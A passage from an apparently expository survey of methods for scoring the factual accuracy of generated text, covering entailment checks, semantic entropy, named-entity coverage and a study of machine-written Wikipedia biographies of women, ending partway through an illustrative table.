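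Replacing the E2E templates with one generic template for every fact ("The [attribute] of [subject] is [value]") lowered the score from 93.3% to 87.4%. Some errors came from conventions that an entailment model can't be expected to follow. For example, the dataset accepts "adult only" as a way to say that a restaurant isn't family-friendly, but the model labeled it as unsupported by the data.

WebNLG covers a wider range of subjects, and its 2,230 outputs have ratings from crowdworkers. The method's confidence had a Spearman correlation (a correlation between rankings) of about 0.63 with the average rating. Earlier work had reported 0.59 for BLEU and 0.73 for METEOR, two metrics that compare an output's wording with human-written references. The entailment method therefore fell between the two, but it needed no reference texts. Raters tended to give lower ratings to accurate texts that were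 clumsy, which may have favoured METEOR, since clumsy text probably shares less wording with a good reference.

Dušek and Kasner then inspected 100 WebNLG outputs on which their method and the crowdworkers disagreed. They sided with the method in 42 cases and with the crowdworkers in 51, and found the other 7 unclear or wrong on both sides. On E2E, they sided with the method in 45 of 100 disagreements and with the script in 34. They conclude that the true accuracy is probably higher than the reported figures. They may be right, but they were judging their own method. They also looked only at disagreements, which can reveal where the method was wrongly marked as failing but not where the method and the labels made the same mistake.

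The method was less accurate on human writing. It was 97.8% accurate on 400 expert-labelled outputs from one E2E system, but only 70.0% accurate on 200 human-written descriptions, compared with 88.5% for the handwritten script. Leaving out one noisy attribute raised the method's accuracy to 76.5%. People phrase the same facts in many more ways than the systems of 2020 did. A method that works on formulaic output may therefore do much worse on a biography with more varied wording, whether a person or a model wrote it.

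The closed list of facts justifies the two-way check. The E2E task is to express everything in the input and nothing else, so leaving out a fact is an error, and so is adding a statement about the restaurant, even a true one. If a system is supposed to choose which facts to mention, Dušek and Kasner advise checking only for hallucinations, or running both checks against the chosen facts. Biographers always choose which facts to mention, so another writer could produce a biography that is as accurate as the reference but includes different facts.

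### Semantic entropy

Mutual entailment also has a use that requires no reference at all. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it to estimate when a language model is unsure of an answer. The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question from the same model, typically ten.
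2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

If $p(c)$ is the probability that an answer falls in group $c$, semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c) \log p(c)$$

The probabilities can come from the language model itself. If they aren't available, the share of samples in each group can replace them.

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). If each wording counts separately, the entropy is 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33. The lower figure better describes the model's uncertainty, because the first two answers differ only in wording.

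This method relies only on step 1 of the earlier argument, that two texts mean the same thing exactly when each entails the other. It doesn't assume that any of the answers are true, and an answer that doesn't match another starts a new group. But high entropy often accompanies errors. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It separated right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping.

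Extra detail is still a problem for the strict test. The researchers asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, and some samples gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The test put these in different groups, so the model appeared uncertain even though its answers were compatible.

Farquhar and colleagues also applied the method to biographies, but without comparing whole sentences or requiring strict mutual entailment. GPT-4 wrote about 21 people, and the researchers split the texts into 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Two answers counted as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. For example, "born in Chicago" and "born in Chicago in 1968" would count as equivalent. The researchers loosened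 the rule because their entailment model missed more equivalent answers than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did.

### Does the grouping work?

To check the grouping, Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two question sets. Their MNLI-trained model agreed with the labels 92.7% of the time on one and about 95% on the other. Accuracy fell to 61% when they raised the sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness, until many answers were nonsense. They also acknowledged that the groups can depend on the order of the answers. The algorithm compares a new answer only with the first member of each group, which is enough only if two answers that each match a third also match each other. A model's judgements don't always meet that condition.

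More recent tests on short answers give similar figures. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) had a person group 100 answers to each of 131 questions, such as one asking for the name of a continent. They then measured how often each method agreed with that person on whether two answers belonged together. An entailment model agreed on 85% of pairs when the answers had several meanings and 89% when they all meant the same. A language model prompted to judge entailment agreed on 84% and 80%, respectively. Grouping answers by how similar their numerical representations were came close, with 82% and 80% at its best settings.

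In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), Claude 4.5 judged the groups of answers and people reviewed its judgements. The grouping was 94% accurate. Most errors were equivalent answers placed in separate groups, often wordy ways of saying that the model didn't know.

Results are much worse when answers differ in length. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired the shortest correct answer to each of 1,000 questions with the longest. In one pair, the short answer is Charles Darwin's name, and the long one is a full sentence that says he wrote *The Origin of Species* and gives the date. The average entailment probability over both directions was only 0.291, which the paper attributes to the added detail.

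Added detail can't be the whole explanation, because it prevents entailment only from the short answer to the long one. Even if that direction always scored zero, the other direction must have averaged only 0.58. The model probably also had trouble with bare names, since "Charles Darwin" isn't a statement that a sentence can entail. These pairs are deliberately extreme, so the result doesn't contradict the high accuracy on typical short answers. But reference and generated sentences in a biography also differ in detail, and the bidirectional score applies the same strict test to them.

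When answers are bare names, the usual remedy is to supply the question, and Kuhn and colleagues placed it before each answer. But in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), adding the labels "Question" and "Answer" lowered an MNLI model's entailment probabilities even for nearly identical answers, perhaps because MNLI contains little text in that format. The same paper describes several answers that correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital but added invented details about its history and region. Because those details conflicted, semantic entropy rose almost to its maximum. The researchers solved the problem by extracting a short answer from each response before grouping.

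Entailment may not be worth using for very short answers. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) compared it with a simple rule that groups answers if they are identical after ignoring punctuation, articles and capitalization. On two sets of factual questions, replacing this rule with a small entailment model lowered the AUC for detecting errors by 1.1 to 2.6 points on a 100-point scale for every method that relied on agreement between answers. Of 200 sampled pairs that the model had grouped together, 8% clearly didn't belong together. A stronger entailment model might do better.

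### Errors that a model repeats

Even if the answers were grouped perfectly, semantic entropy would measure only their consistency. Suppose a model answers ten times that Holt joined Argonne in 2001, which is the wrong year. All ten answers form one group, so the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be if all ten gave the correct year. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method targets what they call confabulation, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and that it doesn't help with systematic errors.

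*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines self-consistent errors as wrong answers for which 15 further samples all mean the same as the model's default answer, according to Kuhn and colleagues' entailment test. Semantic entropy can't detect these errors because their entropy is zero by definition.

Errors that a model repeats consistently matter most where a misconception is widespread. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the AUC for separating the two was only 0.58, close to chance.

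Chejarla measured how often eight models repeated their errors on six sets of questions. When a model's default answer was wrong, a new sample from the same model gave the same wrong answer 41% to 77% of the time, depending on the question set. The rates were highest on multiple-choice questions, which offer few wrong answers to choose from. A model from a different family repeated the error less often, 19% to 44% of the time. Pooling samples from two families raised the AUC of semantic entropy by 1.7 to 4.0 points, but pooling can't detect an error that both models make.

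## Named-entity coverage as a test of content

Named-entity coverage is the share of a reference's names that also appear in the output. Fan and Gardent used it to measure how much of the reference's information a biography covers. It is somewhat useful for this, but it compares only names, so a text that contains all the right ones can still be false.

### From names to knowledge-base entries

The calculation usually has three steps. First, a named-entity recogniser, a model trained to mark names in text, finds the names in both texts. An entity linker then matches each name to an entry in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia, so that "Argonne" and "Argonne National Laboratory" count as the same entity. Finally, the software compares the two sets of entries. Some versions skip the linking and compare the names directly.

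Fan and Gardent used the linker BLINK, which Wu, Petroni and colleagues built from models based on BERT in *Scalable Zero-shot Entity Linking with Dense Entity Retrieval* (2019). BLINK needs a separate recogniser to find names. *MMEAD* (2023), which added entity links to a large collection of web text, used Flair as the recogniser.

BLINK begins by retrieving candidates with a bi-encoder, a pair of networks that work separately. One network turns a name and the words around it into a vector, or list of numbers. The other does the same for each entry's title and description, which for Wikipedia is the first ten sentences of the article. The score for a name $m$ and an entry $e$ is the dot product of their vectors:

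$$s(m, e) = \mathbf{y}_m \cdot \mathbf{y}_e$$

An entry's vector doesn't depend on the name being looked up, so the software can compute it in advance. Computing the vectors for 5.9 million Wikipedia entries took 2.8 hours on eight graphics cards. Finding the 100 best candidates then took about 9 milliseconds per name.

Next, a cross-encoder takes the name, its context and one candidate's description as a single input and gives the match a new score. It can compare individual words in the context with words in the description, but it is too slow to run on millions of entries. BLINK therefore runs it only on the retrieved candidates and picks the one with the highest score.

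In one test sentence about Ronaldo's goals for Juventus, the bi-encoder linked the name to the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo, while the cross-encoder correctly linked it to Cristiano Ronaldo, apparently because of the word "Juventus". Context can also cause cross-encoder errors. In a sentence about "Ancient Greek and Indian philosophers", the bi-encoder linked "Ancient Greek" correctly, but the cross-encoder linked it to the entry on ancient Greek philosophy.

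BLINK's accuracy depends heavily on the test:

- On TACKBP-2010, a set of names from news and web documents, it linked 94.5% correctly after training on similar examples.
- On the same set, it scored 91.5% without that extra training and with all of Wikipedia to choose from, which is closer to how an evaluator would use it.
- On a set whose test names never appeared in the training data, it scored 76.8%.
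- On fan-written encyclopedias about subjects absent from its training data, it scored 63.0%.

All these figures assume that something else has already found the names correctly.

Coverage depends on the links in both texts. If BLINK were right 91.5% of the time and its errors in the two texts were unrelated, it would link a given name correctly in both about 84% of the time. In practice, the loss may be smaller, because two identical errors still produce a match and a text may mention the same person several times.

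People with no entry are a bigger problem. Wu and colleagues assume that every name has one and leave other cases to future work, so BLINK links an unlisted person to somebody else. Mira Holt is invented, so BLINK would link her to another person's entry. She would still count as a match if BLINK linked her to the same wrong entry in both texts, but would count as missing if it linked "Mira Holt" to one person and "Holt" to another. BLINK could also link two unrelated people to the same famous namesake, producing a false match.

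*Reveal the Unknown* (2023) adds a "NIL" option to BLINK for names with no entry. This would help with biographies, which often mention parents, teachers and colleagues who have no Wikipedia article. But the software would still have to compare those people by name, because if it treated NIL as an ordinary entry, every unlisted person would match every other.

### Three formulas

Let $E_R$, $E_G$ and $E_S$ be the sets of entities in the reference, the generated text and the source, and let $E_D$ be the set in a document that the evaluator treats as the ground truth. Researchers use three main ratios:

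$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|E_G \cap E_R|}{|E_R|}$$

$$\text{precision-source} = \frac{|E_G \cap E_S|}{|E_G|}$$

$$\text{named-entity error} = \frac{|E_G \setminus E_D|}{|E_G|}$$

Coverage is a form of recall: the share of the reference's names that the text includes. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) introduced precision-source, the share of a summary's names that the source contains, in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) defined named-entity error for text written without a source in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, using a Wikipedia article as the ground truth. If the ground-truth document is the source, named-entity error equals 1 minus precision-source.

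An invented name can't lower coverage, because coverage divides by the number of names in the reference. Precision-source and named-entity error divide by the number of names in the generated text, so every invented name worsens the score. Like other measures of precision, they don't detect omissions.

Filtering the training data can improve one ratio and slightly worsen another. Nan and colleagues trained BART after removing reference summaries, or sentences within them, that contained names missing from the article. On XSum, the collection of BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues also studied, precision-source rose from 93.6% to 98.2%, while coverage of the reference's names fell from 80.3% to 79.6%.

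Nan and colleagues match names without a linker, accepting a generated name if any word or phrase in it, apart from words such as "the", appears in the source. This allows "Harvard University" to match "Harvard", but taken literally, the rule would also match "Stanford University" to any article that contains the word "university". They checked ten reference summaries by hand and found no mistakes, but ten is too few to show how often such false matches happen. Lee and colleagues also accept partial matches.

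The matching rule can greatly change the results. Nan and colleagues found about 79% of the names in XSum's human-written summaries in the corresponding articles. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (Xiao and Carenini, 2022) reports only 39.85% for the same dataset. Xiao and Carenini probably counted more kinds of entity, since they found 2.7 per summary and Nan and colleagues found 2.1, and they may have required closer matches. Entity scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the formulas are identical.

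### Scoring the Mira Holt text

Excluding dates, the Holt reference contains five named entities: Mira Holt, Chicago, Northwestern University, Argonne National Laboratory and the Garvan-Olin Medal. The generated text includes all of them except the medal, so its coverage is 4/5. We assume that the linker makes no mistakes and that Holt has her own entry.

Now consider a different text about her:

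- "Mira Holt first visited Chicago at the age of 20."
- "She never attended Northwestern University."
- "She left Argonne National Laboratory for good in 1990."
- "She has never won the Garvan-Olin Medal."

Every sentence in the text contradicts the reference, but its coverage is 5/5 because it names all five entities. The table compares the text with the original and with versions that have smaller changes. Named-entity error uses the reference as the ground-truth document.

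| Version of the generated text | Coverage | Named-entity error | True sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0/4 | 3/4 |
| G3 corrected from "left" to "joined" | 4/5 | 0/4 | 4/4 |
| G3 deleted | 3/5 | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| False sentence added: "She later moved to Caltech." | 4/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| False throughout | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/4 |

Correcting G3 makes the whole text true without changing coverage, because "left" and "joined" aren't names. Deleting G3 also removes the error, but it lowers coverage from 80% to 60%, since no other sentence mentions Argonne. A developer who looked only at coverage would therefore keep the false sentence rather than delete it.

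Named-entity error does penalise the sentence about Caltech, but it would give the same penalty if Holt really had moved there, because the reference doesn't mention Caltech. The text that is false throughout has no named-entity errors.

### Wrong relations, dates and quantities

Xiao and Carenini divide inconsistencies in summaries into entity errors, where the summary names something the source doesn't mention, and relation errors, where the names all come from the source but the summary connects them incorrectly. Comparing sets of names can't reveal relation errors. "Holt supervised Ana Ruiz" and "Ana Ruiz supervised Holt" contain the same two names, so all three formulas give them the same score. Nan and colleagues leave relation errors to future work.

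One alternative is to compare relations directly. According to *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Goodrich and colleagues (2019) broke texts into triplets of subject, relation and object, and measured how many of a summary's triplets agreed with the source. The two sentences about Ruiz produce different triplets, as do "Holt joined Argonne" and "Holt left Argonne". This method needs software that extracts relations reliably, and extracting relations is harder than finding names. In 2021, Nan and colleagues considered the available tools too inaccurate for practical use.

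The comparison often omits dates and quantities as well. Nan and colleagues exclude dates, times and numbers because people write them in too many ways to match easily. Under that rule, changing Holt's year of birth from 1968 to 1986 has no effect on any of the scores. Including dates would catch this error, but not a correct year attached to the wrong event. In G3, for example, "1999" would match the reference even though the sentence about that year is false.

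Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, score entities, relations and quantities separately, then combine the three scores. For quantities, they accept rounded figures within 5% of the original and sums of numbers in the source, such as a half-year total from two quarterly ones. Years need a different rule, since 5% of 1999 is about 100 years. The researchers include a rule for dates, but they accept a match under any rule, so the software would have to exclude years from the 5% test.

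In one count, entity errors made up 25% of the errors in financial summaries and 38% in news summaries, with medical and legal summaries in between. The rest involved relations or quantities. If those proportions are typical, even a perfect check of names would miss most errors.

### Namesakes, synonyms and broader terms

Plain name matching treats two people with the same name as one. Partial matching makes this worse, since "Holt" could match Mira Holt's sister or an unrelated politician. Linking can distinguish such people if the context is clear, as in the Ronaldo example. But it only identifies the person a sentence mentions and can't detect a biography that merges true claims about two namesakes.

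The opposite problem occurs when texts use different names for the same thing. Katwe and colleagues give a medical example in which the source says "myocardial infarction", the reference says "MI" and the summary says "heart attack". Their ordinary entity score treats these as three separate entities. The score combines five quantities rather than measuring coverage alone. It gives credit for entities that the summary shares with the reference and penalises unsupported and missing ones, so it counts each synonym both as an invention and as an omission.

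One study compared a good summary that used synonyms with a bad one that invented medical conditions. It then repeated the comparison after linking each term to a concept in the Unified Medical Language System, a medical knowledge base that groups synonyms.

| Score | Good summary | Bad summary |
|---|---|---|
| Entity score, plain matching | 0.272 | 0.298 |
| Entity score, concept linking | 0.470 | 0.345 |
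| Combined score, plain matching | 0.299 | 0.339 |
| Combined score, concept linking | 0.353 | 0.357 |

Plain matching ranked the bad summary higher, and concept linking reversed the order. The change is larger than it looks because the entity formula can only produce values between about 0.20 and 0.64. The bad summary's combined score was still slightly higher.

This example also seems unusually favourable to linking. The good summary gained almost 0.2, whereas on 50 real medical articles, concept linking raised the entity score in 88% of cases, but by only 0.007 on average and at most about 0.11. Synonyms can reverse a ranking, but the small average gain gives little reason to think they often do.

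Linking doesn't help with terms that are related but not equivalent. Xiao and Carenini describe an article about a campaign to keep a statue of a Royal Marine in Portsmouth. A machine summary says the statue is in Hampshire. Portsmouth is in Hampshire, so this is true, but the article never mentions the county. Precision-source counts "Hampshire" as unsupported, and coverage counts "Portsmouth" as missing. The two places have separate Wikipedia entries, so even a perfect linker would not change either result.

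### True names that the source lacks

Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 entities in BART's summaries. The articles supported 67.7% of them, 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and labelled non-factual. The remaining 1.9% misrepresented the article, for instance by attaching one of its numbers to the wrong event. These results don't support the assumption that unsupported names are usually false, which an evaluator has to make when using precision-source or named-entity error to measure truth.

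Cao and colleagues also tested how well simple word overlap with the article could classify the entities. Overlap was 92.9% accurate at identifying whether an entity was supported, but only 81.3% accurate at identifying whether it was factual. By comparison, calling every entity factual would have been right about 85% of the time across the labelled data, excluding the entities that misrepresented the article.

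Their own classifier reached 91.0% on factuality using word overlap and two probabilities for each entity, one from a language model given the article and one from a model without it. Word overlap is thus a good test of whether the source supports an entity, but judging whether the entity is factual requires other information.

### Coverage as a measure of breadth

Coverage makes more sense as a rough measure of how much of a subject an article deals with. A biography of Holt that never mentions Argonne probably omits an important part of her career. A system that gathers better material should, on average, mention more of the people and institutions that appear in a good human-written article.

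In *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used named-entity coverage, which they call entity recall, to test the content of articles written by STORM. This system researches a topic online by asking questions from several perspectives, then writes an outline and an article. STORM's articles contained 14.1% of the named entities in the human-written versions, compared with 12.6% for the best alternative and 5.1% for a language model that wrote without searching. The researchers assessed verifiability separately, by checking whether the cited pages supported each sentence.

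Ten experienced Wikipedia editors compared STORM with the best alternative on 20 topics. They gave STORM an average of 4.00 out of 7 for coverage, against 3.58 for the other system. This difference agrees with the entity scores, but it was not significant at the 5% level ($p = 0.084$). The averages for verifiability were almost the same, at 3.80 for STORM and 3.85 for the other system.

When editors preferred the other system's article, they often rated STORM's as less verifiable. The researchers traced many of these low ratings to unsupported connections between separate facts. Entity recall wouldn't detect this problem, because a sentence can make such a connection while using only correct names.

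A low score doesn't always mean that an article is thin. STORM's articles omitted about 86% of the reference's entities, yet one editor thought they had more depth than Wikipedia's, while others found them less informative. Two good articles on the same topic can differ in many of the people and places they mention, so the score is more useful for comparing systems on the same topics than as an absolute grade.

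Even these comparisons can favour systems just for mentioning more names. In *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared STORM with their own system, MOG, and with a simpler one that searches the web and writes each section from the results. Their references were 100 Wikipedia articles that editors had flagged for expansion, which averaged only 249 words and 25 entities. The last column of the table is a rough estimate from the averages, since the researchers don't report it.

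| System | Words | Entities | Share of the reference's entities covered | Estimated share of the output's entities in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-based system | 1,674 | 74 | 26.2% | 9% |
| STORM | 1,647 | 52 | 20.1% | 10% |
| MOG | 2,049 | 131 | 31.3% | 6% |

MOG had the highest coverage, but it named more than twice as many entities as STORM. By this estimate, roughly 94% of the entities in its articles weren't in the reference. Many are probably correct, since the aim was to expand short articles, but coverage doesn't measure whether they are. Coverage depends less on length in words than on the number of names. STORM and the search-based system produced articles of almost equal length, and the one with more names had higher coverage. Yu and colleagues also report recall for numbers, which partly makes up for the missing dates and quantities, and they check citations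 separately.

*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, measures coverage of facts instead of names. It tests research agents, which are AI systems that search the web and write reports, against 100 recent Wikipedia articles that had passed an editorial review. A language model extracts a list of facts from each Wikipedia article. For each fact, the software finds the ten most relevant statements in the agent's article, and the model classifies them as agreeing with the fact, conflicting with it or doing neither. Fact coverage is the share of facts that the agent's statements agree with, which is recall measured against the Wikipedia article.

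The best agent on this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, covered 30.8% of the facts. In a case study on parasitic ants, all the agents covered general definitions but missed precise figures, such as numbers of genes.

Fact coverage reflects some errors that entity coverage does not. In the Holt example, correcting "left" to "joined" raises fact coverage from 2/5 to 3/5, while entity coverage stays at 4/5. But neither measure falls when a text adds false statements.

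Wang and colleagues therefore also report what percentage of each agent's statements conflict with Wikipedia. Both figures are necessary, as the results for two agents show. An agent called Deep Researcher covered 5.6% of the facts, and one that ran GPT-4.1 in the LangChain framework covered 7.1%. But 10% of Deep Researcher's statements conflicted with Wikipedia, compared with 25% of the GPT-4.1 agent's.

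## Both scores in a study of generated biographies

Fan and Gardent (2022) reported both scores for three systems that generated Wikipedia-style biographies, and paid people to check a sample of the text. All three systems used BART, which accepts only 1,024 tokens of input, and much stronger models have since replaced it. The study is still useful because it reports the two scores alongside human judgements of similar text.

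### The task and the systems

Each system received a person's name, one or more occupations and the results of a search of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. It used these to write a full article one section at a time, ending each section by generating the heading of the next. The researchers removed Wikipedia pages from the search results so that no system could copy the article it was supposed to write.

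The systems differed in the material they could use for each section:

- The baseline was BART, fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. It received roughly the first 1,000 tokens of the search results, in the search engine's order.
- The retrieval system compared every sentence in the results with the person's name, occupations and section heading, and passed about 40 of the most relevant sentences to BART.
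- The caching system did the same but also stored the network's internal states from the previous section, so that a new section could refer to earlier text and repeat less of it.

The training data contained 677,085 biographies. For testing, the researchers wanted people about whom good evidence was hard to find. Wikipedia editors had identified a lack of online sources as a major obstacle to writing about women, so the researchers collected 1,527 Wikipedia biographies of women as references. These cover 808 scientists, 164 women in Asia, 136 women in Africa and 419 other women. The articles average 766 words.

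### The automatic scores

The researchers reported ROUGE-L alongside the bidirectional entailment score and named-entity coverage. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording by finding the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

| System | ROUGE-L | Bidirectional entailment score (%) | Named-entity coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART baseline | 17.4 | 15.8 | 21.9 |
| With retrieval | 18.8 | 17.2 | 23.1 |
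| With retrieval and caching | 19.3 | 17.9 | 23.4 |

The paper labels these results "test set", but it used two test sets: the women's biographies and a general sample from WikiSum, a dataset that pairs Wikipedia articles with web pages. The ROUGE-L figures are identical to those in the "Women" column of another table in the paper, which suggests that all three scores describe the women's biographies. Fan's doctoral thesis, *Text Generation with and without Retrieval* (2021), confirms this by labelling the same results as coming from the newly built dataset.

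All three scores rise slightly with each addition to the system. In a biography of 35 sentences, an increase from 15.8% to 17.9% is less than one extra matched sentence. The researchers reported that retrieval raised ROUGE-L by a statistically significant amount, but they gave no significance tests for entailment or coverage.

The scores also give little idea of how badly a biography could go wrong. The paper includes three randomly chosen examples, and two of them contradict themselves. One introduces Ashley McKenzie as a Canadian film director born in Montreal. The next section says she was born in London, and the one after that calls her a contestant on the TV show *The X Factor*, possibly because the search had also found pages about someone else with the same name. The other example says the ornithologist Joan Paton died in 1962, then says she retired in 1972 and died in 1984.

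A reader can tell without any reference that these texts contain false statements. Neither score can detect the contradictions directly, because neither compares the sentences of a text with one another. The coverage score would even be higher for including "London" if the reference on McKenzie mentioned the city for some other reason.

The researchers suggest that a detailed search query helps to avoid namesakes. In a separate test on development data, searching by name alone gave a ROUGE-L of 19.6. Adding the person's occupation, which should do most to separate namesakes, raised it only to 19.8, and adding the section heading raised it to 21.4. Most of the gain therefore probably came from finding material on the right topic, and ROUGE-L doesn't measure whether there were fewer mix-ups between people.

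### What the annotators found

For the human evaluation, crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked 100 generated sections of 200 to 500 words, with one annotator per section. The researchers forced each generated section to be about as long as its reference section so that length would not influence the judgements. For each generated sentence, annotators decided whether its information appeared in the full reference section and whether it appeared in the web documents the system had cited. They then checked whether each reference sentence's information appeared in the generated section.

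The results were poor:

- 68% of the generated information was not in the reference.
- Annotators could verify 17% of this added information in the web evidence.
- 71% of the reference's information was missing from the generated text.

The 17% is a share of the added information, not of the whole text. The remaining 32% of the generated information was in the reference, so the total with some support was

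$$32\% + 0.17 \times 68\% \approx 44\%$$

Annotators marked about 56% of the sentences as unsupported in either place. This doesn't mean that 56% of the text was false, because they counted a sentence as supported only if all of it was. In an extreme case, if every sentence contained two facts and one fact in each unsupported sentence had support, 72% of the facts would be supported, but only 44% of the sentences would be counted as supported.

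The cited documents were also only a small part of the web, so a statement missing from them could still be true. And a supported statement could be false if, for example, a system cited a page about a different Ashley McKenzie and the annotator accepted a claim that was true only of that person. Each section had only one annotator, so the study couldn't measure how often two people would have agreed.

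In Meta AI's post announcing the system, *Their stories should be celebrated* (2022), Fan cautioned that the 68% figure "could mean several things". The system might have been good at finding new information, she wrote, but it was hard to know which of it was accurate.

With newer systems, absence from the reference seems to be an even weaker sign of error. Wang and colleagues tested eleven research agents. The agents missed most of the facts in Wikipedia's articles, but for ten of them, only 7.6% to 11.4% of statements conflicted with Wikipedia. Some of the other statements may also have been false, since errors about things the articles don't mention wouldn't show up as conflicts.

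Yu and colleagues measure only recall when they compare generated articles with Wikipedia. They argue that no single version of an article is definitive, and they don't want to penalise a system, as the bidirectional entailment score does, for including more than the human writer did.

### Why the study doesn't validate the scores

The human evaluation does not necessarily support the automatic scores, although some of the numbers are fairly close. The full system covered 23.4% of the reference's named entities, and annotators found 29% of the reference's information in the generated text. The entailment score was 17.9%, while annotators found 32% of the generated information in the reference. The entailment score should be lower, since it requires a match in both directions with a single reference sentence.

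But the automatic scores cover whole biographies of any length, while the annotators judged sections of a fixed length. More importantly, the published human results include only one set of percentages, probably for the full system, since annotators needed citations and the baseline produced none. Without human results for all three systems, nobody can tell whether people would have ranked them in the order given by the automatic scores.

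The paper also does not report a correlation between either score and the human judgements. The researchers could have calculated both scores for each of the 100 annotated sections and tested whether sections with higher scores had more supported information. This would have been much more informative than comparing averages, although it would still have tested the scores against support rather than truth.

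The agreement among the three automatic scores is weak evidence too. Two unrelated scores would still rank three systems in the same order one time in six. These scores are also related by design, because all three compare the output with the same reference. A system that reproduces more of the reference will tend to score higher on all three, whether or not the rest of its text is true.

The entailment score also depends on how many of the true sentences have a match, so the share of true sentences could have fallen even though the score rose from 15.8% to 17.9%.

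*SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reference-based entailment score can fall while the evidence for individual sentences improves. The paper describes a system that writes fact-checking articles from supplied documents. One of the competition's official metrics compares the output with a human-written article in both directions and averages the two results. It is less strict than Fan and Gardent's score because it doesn't require both directions to hold for the same pair of sentences.

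The system scored lower than the competition's baseline on this metric (0.245 against 0.298) but higher on citation precision (0.337 against 0.223). A sentence counts towards citation precision only if the cited documents together entail it and none of the citations is unnecessary. Hasan and colleagues conclude that their system supported individual sentences well but didn't reproduce the argument of the human-written article.

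Length may be another reason. The system was instructed to write 250 to 450 words, while the human-written articles averaged 2,105. A short article can't entail most of what a long one says, even if every sentence in the short article is correct.

### People with little web coverage

To find out why the biographies omitted so much, Fan and Gardent examined 250 sentences from the reference articles. About half of the information in those sentences was absent from the web evidence. The other half was at least partly present, but the system had not retrieved it.

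Taken literally, this means that the system retrieved none of the information in the 250 sentences. But the generated sections contained 29% of the reference's information, so the researchers may have sampled only sentences that the system had missed. If the sample represents all reference sentences, a system that used only the web evidence could have conveyed at most about 50% of the reference. If it represents only the missing 71%, the limit was about 65%, which is the 29% that the system conveyed plus half of the rest.

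The limit is probably lower for people with less web coverage. The pages found for the women shared only 24.9% of their vocabulary with the women's biographies, compared with 39.8% for the general sample, in which about 70% of the biographies were of men. The number of pages wasn't the main problem, since the searches returned about 18 per woman out of a maximum of 20.

ROUGE-L followed the same pattern. The full system scored 21.8 on the general sample, 19.3 on women, 18.4 on women in Asia and 17.3 on women in Africa. Retrieval also helped less where evidence was scarce, adding 2.4 points on the general sample but only 0.7 on women in Africa.

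The researchers didn't publish entailment or coverage scores for these groups, so we can only infer how web coverage affects them. For example, the web evidence might contain 16 of the 20 sentences in one scientist's reference but only 8 of the 20 in another's. A system that used all the evidence and invented nothing would convey 80% of the first reference and 40% of the second. If names were spread evenly through the references, named-entity coverage would also be about twice as high for the first scientist, even though both biographies were entirely true.

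The effect on the entailment score depends on what the system does when it runs out of matching material. If it wrote only the 8 supported sentences about the second scientist, the score could still be 100%. If it had to write 20 sentences, the other 12 would have no match and the score would drop to 40%, whether those 12 were true details from other web pages or the system had made them all up.

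Shorter references could lower the score further. The women's articles averaged 766 words, compared with 892 in the general sample, so a true statement about one of them had fewer reference sentences to match. A low score for a group might mean that the system invented more about its members, that the web contained less of the information in their Wikipedia articles, or that those articles were shorter. Comparing scores between groups can't separate these causes.

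Even prominent people can have little written about them online. Donna Strickland had no Wikipedia article until days after she won the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physics, which Fan and Gardent attribute to a lack of web content about her. Models that generate text without looking up sources can have similar gaps. In slides from the talk *Generating Text from various sources into multiple languages*, Gardent (2024) reports that ChatGPT 3.5 had information about the mathematician Henri Poincaré but not about Ashley McKenzie.

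There is some evidence that newer systems have the same problem. Wang and colleagues found that research agents tended to do better on subjects whose Wikipedia articles had more page views, with a correlation of 0.48. Article length made almost no difference. They suggest that information on popular subjects is easier to find, though page views are only a rough guide to how much the web contains about a person.

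## How closely the scores follow human judgement

A score can follow human judgement by ranking systems in the same order as people do, by ranking single texts in the same order, or by identifying the texts that contain errors. A developer choosing between two models needs only the ranking of systems, but an editor checking a biography before publication needs the score to detect errors.

A small invented example shows how far these can come apart. Three systems each write two biographies, and people check every sentence.

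| System | Biography | True sentences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90% | 0.4 |
| A | 2 | 70% | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 80% | 0.3 |
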